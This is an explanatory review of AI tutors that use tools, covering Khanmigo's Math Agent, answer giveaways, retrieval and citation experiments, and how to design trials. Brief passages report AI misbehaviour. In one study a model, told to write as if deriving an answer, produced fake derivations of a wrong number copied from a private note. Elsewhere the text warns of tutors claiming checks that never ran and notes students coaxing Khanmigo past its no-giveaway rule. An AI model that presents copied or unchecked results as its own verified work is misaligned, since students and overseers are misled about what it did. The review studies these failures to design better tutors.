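The biggest time saving came from adding two sentences to the agent's prompt that asked for a concise response with short steps. Khan Academy reports on its blog that this saved three seconds. Together with the 32.7% figure, that suggests replies had been taking about nine seconds, although one figure is a mean and the other a median.

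Skipping the agent outside math courses saved almost as much time as having a small model read each conversation, so Khan Academy launched the simpler rule. A student calculating a force or a concentration in a science course therefore no longer gets the check, a drawback that the averages may not show. A developer could instead mark individual exercises as needing calculation, which is still a fixed rule and adds no delay when a student writes.

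It is less clear that faster replies help students learn. The best evidence comes from *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,383 people took a practice test for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, and its average gain was statistically equivalent to that of human tutoring. The AI tutors' typical reply times ranged from 1.9 to 31 seconds.

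In the 1,137 math sessions with an AI tutor, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages did more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice had larger gains. The researchers adjusted for the tutor, starting score and test version. They did not randomize reply time, so these links are correlational, and the influence could run the other way. For example, a student who sends many short messages may get short replies, which take less time to write. The same associations were not significant in the verbal sessions.

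The links also imply that reply time has a very small effect on learning gain. Replies that were ten seconds faster were associated with 5.2 more messages per session, ten more messages with 0.52 more correct practice problems, and ten more correct problems with 5.6 percentage points of gain. Multiplied together, these figures imply about 0.15 of a percentage point more gain for replies ten seconds faster. Across the twelve tutors, reply time had almost no correlation with learning gain, and the slowest, GPT-5.5 Pro, had the second-highest average gain. Cutting needless output is worthwhile because students dislike waiting and tokens cost money, but these figures are no reason to save three seconds by dropping a check that catches real errors.

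### How a worked solution reaches the student

In the experiment, restricting the Math Agent to checking the student's own steps affected teaching much more than speed. Previously, the agent also returned guidance for the tutor, which could include the remaining steps. If a student has reached 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and asks what to do next, an agent that solves the equation might return "subtract 2x, add 12, so x = 17". The tutor model receives this fluent, correct continuation just before replying and can easily repeat it. If the agent checks only the student's work, it returns "no errors so far", and the tutor model has to write the hint itself.

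Udeshi and colleagues suspect that the guidance influenced the reply too much and weakened the tutor's main instructions, which included not giving away answers. The position and wording of the solution may matter more than its presence. In a test set that Khan Academy built from past giveaways, the tutor's main prompt already contained the correct answer, so the problem seems to have been a ready-made way to reach the answer, not just the answer itself. The tutor model also matters, since giveaways fell by 96.7% when Khan Academy moved the tutor from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

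*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that has been given the answer reveals it early in its explanation. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, 1,000 word problems and asked it to write explanations, sometimes with a private note containing the answer. When asked for the answer before explaining anything, the model was right 99.8% of the time with the note and 11.6% without it. The researchers then kept the first tenth of each explanation written with the note, removed the note and asked again. The model was right 12.6% of the time, about the same as for explanations written without the note (11.3%). A tutor can therefore have the answer without revealing it early, at least in a single explanation with no student pressing for it.

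The same experiment shows how a wrong tool result can mislead a model. A correct note raised the model's accuracy from 78.2% to 89.1%, but a note that was off by one lowered it to 61.3%. The model had been told to write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem, and 272 of the 387 wrong explanations it then gave ended with the number from the note. A student would have seen what looked like a derivation of a number the model had copied. A stronger model might notice the error more often, but Shen and colleagues tested only this one.

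Removing the guidance from the Math Agent also lowered cognitive engagement by 18.1%. This metric measures whether students reason with the tutor instead of passively asking for answers. Udeshi and colleagues think engagement fell because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. The increase in turns per conversation fits that explanation, since repeated requests add turns without adding reasoning. Because turns rose while engagement fell, the number of messages is a poor measure of engagement. Alternatively, the guidance may have helped the tutor ask better questions, and some students may have stopped reasoning when the hints became vaguer. Next-item correctness isn't among the significant changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether students learned more or less.

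Khan Academy describes what appears to be the same change more favorably on its blog. It reports a 50% reduction in giveaways and lists the quality guardrails for this group of tests as "held steady". It doesn't mention the drop in engagement, although it names cognitive engagement on the blog as one of three core metrics.

The two giveaway figures may be compatible, because Udeshi and colleagues corrected theirs for the LLM judge's mistakes and the blog may not have. The judge wrongly flags 3% of cases without a giveaway and misses 29% of real ones. Neither account gives the underlying rates, but if the true rate fell by about 85%, from 6.2% to 0.9%, the share of cases the judge flagged would fall by only half, from 7.2% to 3.6%.

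Some of the improvement will also wear off. Students soon find new ways to get Khanmigo to give the answer, and Khan Academy reports that it eventually loses part of each gain. Developers should therefore keep measuring after launch how often the tutor gives away answers, instead of relying on a test that lasted a week or two.

### A procedure for each message

The application can first sort messages by what the reply needs. The table uses the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and a course that teaches the sample standard deviation.

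| Student's message | Tool to call | What the tool returns to the tutor | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 right so far?" | Algebra software, on the student's lines only | The first line that doesn't follow | A question about what the 3 multiplies |
| "I got 3.37. Is that correct?" | The course's own formula | Match, no match or not known | Confirmation, or a request to see the working |
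| "When is problem set 4 due?" | Search of the course materials | The passage with the date | The date and a link to the page |
| "What does a variable stand for?" | None | | An explanation |
| "Just tell me the answer" | None | | A smaller hint |

A fixed rule should make the tutor run a check whenever a message asks it to judge work, as in Khanmigo's math courses. Questions about deadlines and course policies should always trigger a search. For other messages, the developer can run a few hundred recorded questions with and without the tool and apply the inequality above to each type of question. The tutor should not use the tool for types where it spoils more answers than it fixes. The results will change with the model, so the developer needs to repeat the test after each upgrade.

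The tool should return only a brief verdict and the location of any error. If the checker needs a full solution, the application can give it one and keep the solution out of the tutor's prompt until the student has submitted an attempt. Withholding the solution sacrifices some accuracy, since Petukhova and colleagues found that tutors made fewer factual errors when they had it. A compromise is to release the solution one step at a time when a student remains stuck. The tool should also distinguish "no error found" from "check did not run", because a tutor that confuses them will approve unchecked work.

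Before the student submits an attempt, the application can compare each draft reply with the stored answer and ask the model to rewrite any draft that contains it. This catches "x = 17" but misses "it's one more than 16", and it raises a false alarm when 17 also appears in the problem. The student also waits longer for the first words, because the application must check the whole draft before showing any of it. After the attempt, the tutor can show the full solution and discuss it, as Khanmigo does. Students need to see the source of a date or quotation so that they can check it, but they don't need to see the code or raw output at either stage unless the course teaches programming.

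**Handling failures.** The application should set a time limit for each tool. If a call fails, the application should remove the tool from the prompt and ask the model again, instead of passing on an empty result. GPT-4.1-mini did far worse with a calculator that returned nothing useful than with no calculator. The new prompt should tell the tutor that no tool has checked the student's work. The tutor can then give a general hint or ask the student to explain a step, but it shouldn't mark the answer right or wrong. If a search for a deadline fails, the tutor should say so and link to the syllabus.

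Before launch, a developer can test whether the tutor's replies claim checks that never happened. The developer switches off each tool in turn, runs the same recorded questions, and counts the replies that still include a claim that something was checked.

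## Effects on learning and trust

A tool can make a tutor's replies more accurate without helping students learn more, because students may rarely use the tutor or may catch its errors themselves. Only one published experiment appears to have compared learning from the same language model with and without a tool, and it found no benefit from the tool.

### The same model with and without retrieval

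The experiment took place online with 109 undergraduates at Oregon State University. Each received a textbook passage on classical and operant conditioning and had to write a five-day plan for changing one of their own bad habits. The researchers randomly assigned students to a RAG tutor that combined GPT-4 Turbo with the textbook chapter, unmodified GPT-4 Turbo, or no AI. Both AI versions had the same interface, and the researchers introduced each as an "AI Psychology Tutor" so that students would expect the same from both. Everyone then took an 18-question quiz.

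| Group | Mean quiz score (out of 18) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9.22 | 3.90 |
| RAG tutor | 10.81 | 4.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval | 11.31 | 3.88 |

Both AI groups scored significantly higher than the group without AI. The half-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p = .283). If the three groups were about equal in size, the results are compatible with retrieval lowering scores by 0.6 standard deviations or raising them by 0.3.

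The significance tests adjust for how much effort students said they had put into the assignment. Students reported this after the quiz, and having an AI tutor may have changed their effort, so the adjustment could distort the comparison. The published means suggest that the RAG group's lead over the group with no AI would not be significant without the adjustment.

Retrieval may also have had few errors to prevent. Classical conditioning is a standard topic in introductory psychology, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4 Turbo already knew the material. They didn't count errors in either version. A course with its own conventions, or a project announced last week, would be a fairer test of retrieval.

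*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) cites Adenuga's comparison of a prompt-only tutor with a RAG tutor. Experts rated the tutors, so the comparison doesn't measure learning. The RAG tutor also used information about the learner's progress, so retrieval wasn't the only difference between the two.

One experiment suggests that giving students more precise information about their errors may not be enough. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practice writing equations for word problems about fences. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback: the correct equation, a general explanation, an explanation of their own error, or a chat in which a tutor guided them toward the answer with questions. The tutor's prompt included the correct equation and a written explanation.

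Explaining a person's own error worked no better than the general explanation, and neither was reliably better than showing only the correct equation. The guided chat raised scores on similar test questions by 0.24 SD compared with the explanations, but took nearly twice as long. A tool that locates a student's error may therefore do little for learning unless the tutor uses the result to make the student try again. Asher and colleagues didn't test the chat without the correct equation, so they can't say how much that equation contributed.

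### Trials against ordinary teaching

Most trials of tutors with tools compare them with teaching that includes no AI tutor, so any difference could come from the tools, the language model, extra practice or the novelty of the software. A finding of no difference is just as hard to interpret. If a tutor without retrieval lowered scores by 0.1 SD and adding retrieval raised them by the same amount, the trial would find no effect even though retrieval had helped.

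*Interact More, Learn More?*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a randomized trial of a RAG tutor in an introductory marketing course. The tutor had no significant effect on students' interest in the course, confidence in their ability or academic performance. Students who used it more often did no better on these measures than those who used it less.

A preprint with the same main title, *Interact more, learn more?*, almost certainly reports the same trial. The course, design and three outcomes match, and in both papers in-person students and students without jobs used the tutor more. Two other preprints may belong to the same project. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports no significant effect in a semester-long trial with about 450 students, some in person and some online, and *GenAI tutors in higher education* covers a tutor in a principles of marketing course as part of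 a series of studies. The four papers should therefore not be counted as four independent failures. With 450 students in two equal groups, a trial can reliably detect effects down to about a quarter of an SD, or somewhat smaller if it adjusts for earlier scores, so a smaller benefit could have been missed.

*A Scalable and Low-Cost Mobile RAG Architecture for AI-Augmented Learning* (Bojorque, Plaza and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects. Over four semesters of a data mining course, one group in each class could choose to use a RAG assistant on their phones, and the other had none. The reported advantage of the group with access grew from 0.56 SD in the first semester to 1.52 SD in the fourth. For comparison, human tutoring raises achievement by about 0.3 SD on average.

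The published statistics are inconsistent with each other. A t-value is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard error of that difference, so readers can recalculate it from the means, standard deviations and group sizes.

| Semester | Students with / without the assistant | Mean grade with / without | Published t | Recalculated t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 / 15 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 3.12 | 1.6 |
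| 2 | 13 / 14 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 5.01 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 16 / 17 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 6.14 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 18 / 19 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 7.28 | 4.8 |

With the recalculated values, the first semester's difference is not significant, but the other three still are. Bojorque and colleagues also list "simulated data approximation" as a limitation, explaining that they lacked individual grades. Until someone repeats the study with complete data, its effect sizes are a poor basis for decisions. Even if the effect sizes are right, they could be due to the language model rather than to retrieval, because the control group had no AI of any kind.

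The largest trial involves Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, which uses software to check mathematics. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. The other grades continued their usual remedial work.

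The program raised math scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The average gain per term was statistically significant, but the yearly estimate for both years combined narrowly missed significance. The gain was about what Khan Academy practice alone would be expected to produce. Students gained roughly 0.007 SD per hour of practice, compared with 0.005 on average in earlier research on the platform without Khanmigo, and 0.009 in the classrooms that used their practice time best.

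Students used Khanmigo very little. In the second year, 96% of students in the usage data sent it at least one message, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers to its questions or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

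With so little use, even an excellent tool could hardly affect test scores. If 5% of the conversations in those sessions contained a tutor error and a tool prevented half of those errors, it would improve about one in every 240 sessions in which a student made a mistake.

Oreopoulos and Low caution that the trial's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI tutor, Khanmigo, so it can't isolate the effect of Khanmigo's mathematics software either. Students in the program practiced on a different platform, with exercises matched to their latest test scores. Control students in 14 of the 18 schools also used some practice software.

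Some trials of AI tutors have found larger gains. Oreopoulos and Low cite one in which Harvard students learned about twice as much physics from a purpose-built tutor as from an active-learning class, and another in which a math tutor on WhatsApp raised scores in Ghana by about 0.36 SD. These results show that AI tutors can help students learn, but not which component is responsible. The LearnLM trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, is harder still to interpret because human tutors checked every draft before students saw it.

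### When the tutor is wrong

Studies that expose learners to known errors show more directly why accuracy matters. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot and programmed it to make factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and other adults, could also use an online textbook and search engines. They could use a button under each reply to report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

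According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the university's account of the study, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors solved 25–30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60–66% for those who didn't.

A gap this large is hard to dismiss, but the study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 15% figure may understate how many errors people noticed, since someone can distrust a reply without reporting it. The chatbot made errors on the topics that the practice problems tested, so the gap shows how much harm an error can do when a student needs that information. It does not measure how much a student would lose from a tutor that is occasionally wrong.

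Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This habit doesn't help a beginner who has no relevant knowledge or has a misconception. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Li suggests introducing such chatbots after students have learned the basics, such as when they are preparing for a test.

A second experiment seems to contradict these results. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback on math problems or feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always correct and those whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly more than those who received none. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain.

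Learners who received only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder about the mathematics. But the tests before and after used the same questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learners could solve new problems.

In one study, learners received feedback on a problem after trying it, while participants in the statistics study could rely on the chatbot when first learning the topic. Neither study tested a tutor with good tools, which makes rare errors among many correct replies. A tutor that is always wrong is easier to distrust.

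The kind of error probably matters too. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* describes feedback that mentioned birds and fish when the exam question was about cats and dogs. A student will probably notice this and lose some time. The researchers expect more lasting harm from wrong explanations that sound convincing, because students can absorb the false idea without noticing. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that chatbot output helped or hindered students depending on the task, though the researchers call for a larger study.

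Students can do much better when their only job is to judge an answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 engineering students judged four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of which were wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but also rejected 21.1% of the correct ones.

Rejecting correct replies is a serious problem when the tutor is usually right. Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 replies, of which 50 are wrong. At these rates, students would reject 46 of the wrong replies and about 200 of the correct ones, so about four out of five rejected replies would be correct. Preventing errors with a tool avoids this loss. The rates are rough because they come from four questions and students who had all studied the subject.

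It is unclear whether experience with AI makes students better at spotting errors. In the engineering study, frequent AI users judged the solutions less accurately, but in the statistics study, people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors.

### Trust, citations and checking

Retrieval may make students trust a tutor more. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* describes NeuroBot TA, an assistant that answers only from approved materials for a medical school course in neuroscience and neurology. The study followed 190 students in two class years, and 143 completed a survey. According to the researchers, students trusted NeuroBot TA much more than general chatbots. More than a quarter of respondents mentioned its trustworthiness and reliability.

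The study did not test a version of NeuroBot without retrieval, so retrieval may not be the reason for this trust. The professor who taught the course had also built the assistant, and students may have taken that as a sign of quality. Some students found the assistant's scope frustratingly narrow, which could push them toward chatbots whose sources are less controlled. Dartmouth also reports that students often lack the expertise to recognize a hallucination.

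More trust could lead students to check less, but this alone is unlikely to cancel the benefit of a tool that removes many errors. Suppose 10% of replies are wrong and students catch 15% of the errors, as in the statistics study. They miss errors in 8.5% of replies. If a tool halves the error rate and students stop checking altogether, they miss errors in 5%. At that detection rate, any tool that removes more than 15% of errors leaves fewer undetected, even if students stop checking. But students who catch most errors on their own would miss more with a tool that halves the error rate if they stopped checking.

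The classroom study of VHIL-E, Stanford's chatbot for its virtual reality course, shows that students will look for errors when a teacher assigns the task. The published statistics imply that the index-only version fixed 37 of the 62 answers that students considered egregiously wrong, but gave an egregiously wrong answer to four of the other 27 questions. Bailenson and colleagues didn't measure trust or learning, so it is unknown whether the students became more careful afterward.

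Citations could encourage students to check answers, because a student who sees the supporting passage beside an answer doesn't have to search a textbook for it. Students also seem to care where answers come from, since those at Dartmouth liked that NeuroBot drew on their own course materials.

A citation can also give students a reason not to check an answer. The medical students used NeuroBot mainly for fact-checking, especially before exams, which suggests that they treated it as an authority. In the statistics study, people had a textbook, a search engine and a bonus for reporting errors, but they still caught few of them.

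No published experiment seems to have compared the same tutor with and without citations, and the Dartmouth account doesn't report how often students opened a source. On balance, the statistics study is the better guide because it measured how people dealt with wrong replies. A developer shouldn't count on students to catch errors just because the tutor cites its sources, and should log how often students open them.

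Warnings also have mixed effects. The course assistant in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) displayed a notice that its responses might contain errors, but the authors doubt that the notice helped much, since students may lack the time or ability to verify every reply.

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. Some students read that Maddox, the fox who gave hints in their algebra software, could make mistakes. The others were only asked to read carefully what Maddox wrote. Maddox's hints were prewritten and had no mistakes in either version. Students who saw the warning asked Maddox for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75), but their error rate didn't change significantly.

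*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the statistics study, tested two changes to the chatbot itself. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. One reason may be that learners can't tell which replies to check when the chatbot expresses doubt about all of them. A tutor connected to tools could express doubt only when a check failed or a search found nothing, but this still needs testing.

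### A trial that would isolate the tool

To isolate the tool's effect, a trial has to keep the model, the teaching instructions and the exercises the same for everyone. Three randomly assigned groups would be enough to study both accuracy and citations:

| Group | What the tutor has | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | No tool | The reply |
| B | The tool | The reply |
| C | The tool | The reply with its source or the result of the check |

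Comparing A with B shows what the tool adds, and comparing B with C shows the effect of letting students see the evidence. A fourth group with no AI would show whether the tutor is worth having, but the trial doesn't need one to evaluate the tool.

The main outcome should be a test of the same skills with new problems, taken without help at least a week later, because immediate results can be misleading. Oreopoulos and Low describe a related experiment in one class, in which AI help improved students' accuracy on the next question but had only a small and uncertain effect on a test a week later. People should also label the errors in a sample of conversations from each group, because a trial can't show the effect of fewer errors if the tool didn't reduce them.

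For a rough estimate of the effect on test scores, suppose the tool reduces the share of skills on which a student gets wrong help from 10% to 4%. Suppose also that wrong help lowers the student's score on related questions by 35 percentage points, about the gap found in the statistics study. The average test score would then rise by 0.06 × 35, or 2.1 points, which is about 0.1 SD if scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 35-point loss comes from practice problems, and the loss on a later test may well be smaller.

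For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of students needed in each group is about

n = 15.7 (1 − r²) / d²

where d is the expected effect in SD and r is the correlation between a pretest and the final test. With d = 0.1 and r = 0.7, each group needs about 800 students. The psychology experiment had about 36 per group and could reliably detect only a difference of about two thirds of an SD.

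How much students use the tutor matters even more. If the tutor reached them after only 17% of their mistakes, as in Tennessee, the expected effect would shrink to 0.017 SD and each group would need almost 28,000 students. The trial should have the tutor offer help after every mistake, as Asher and colleagues did, instead of waiting for students to ask.

A trial should also assign students to groups individually, which is easy to do in software. Students in the same class tend to have similar scores, so assigning whole classes provides less information per student. If each class has 25 students and differences between classes account for a tenth of the variation in scores, each group would need about 2,700 students instead of 800.

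A smaller trial can work if it focuses on topics where the tutor often fails without the tool, which the developer can find beforehand with recorded questions. If the tool reduces wrong help on those topics from 40% to 10%, scores on the related questions should rise by about 10 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points on this shorter test, the effect is 0.35 SD, and about 130 students per group would be enough even without a pretest. The results would apply only to those topics, so the test should also include some ordinary topics to check that the tool does no harm on them.

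The analysis should count every student in the group they were assigned to, even those who never replied to the tutor. Tools will make replies slightly slower, but in StudentBench a tutor's speed had almost no correlation with learning. The tutor without the tool will make errors on its own, so there is no need to plant any. After the final test, the developer should tell students about any wrong replies they received and give them the correct explanations.
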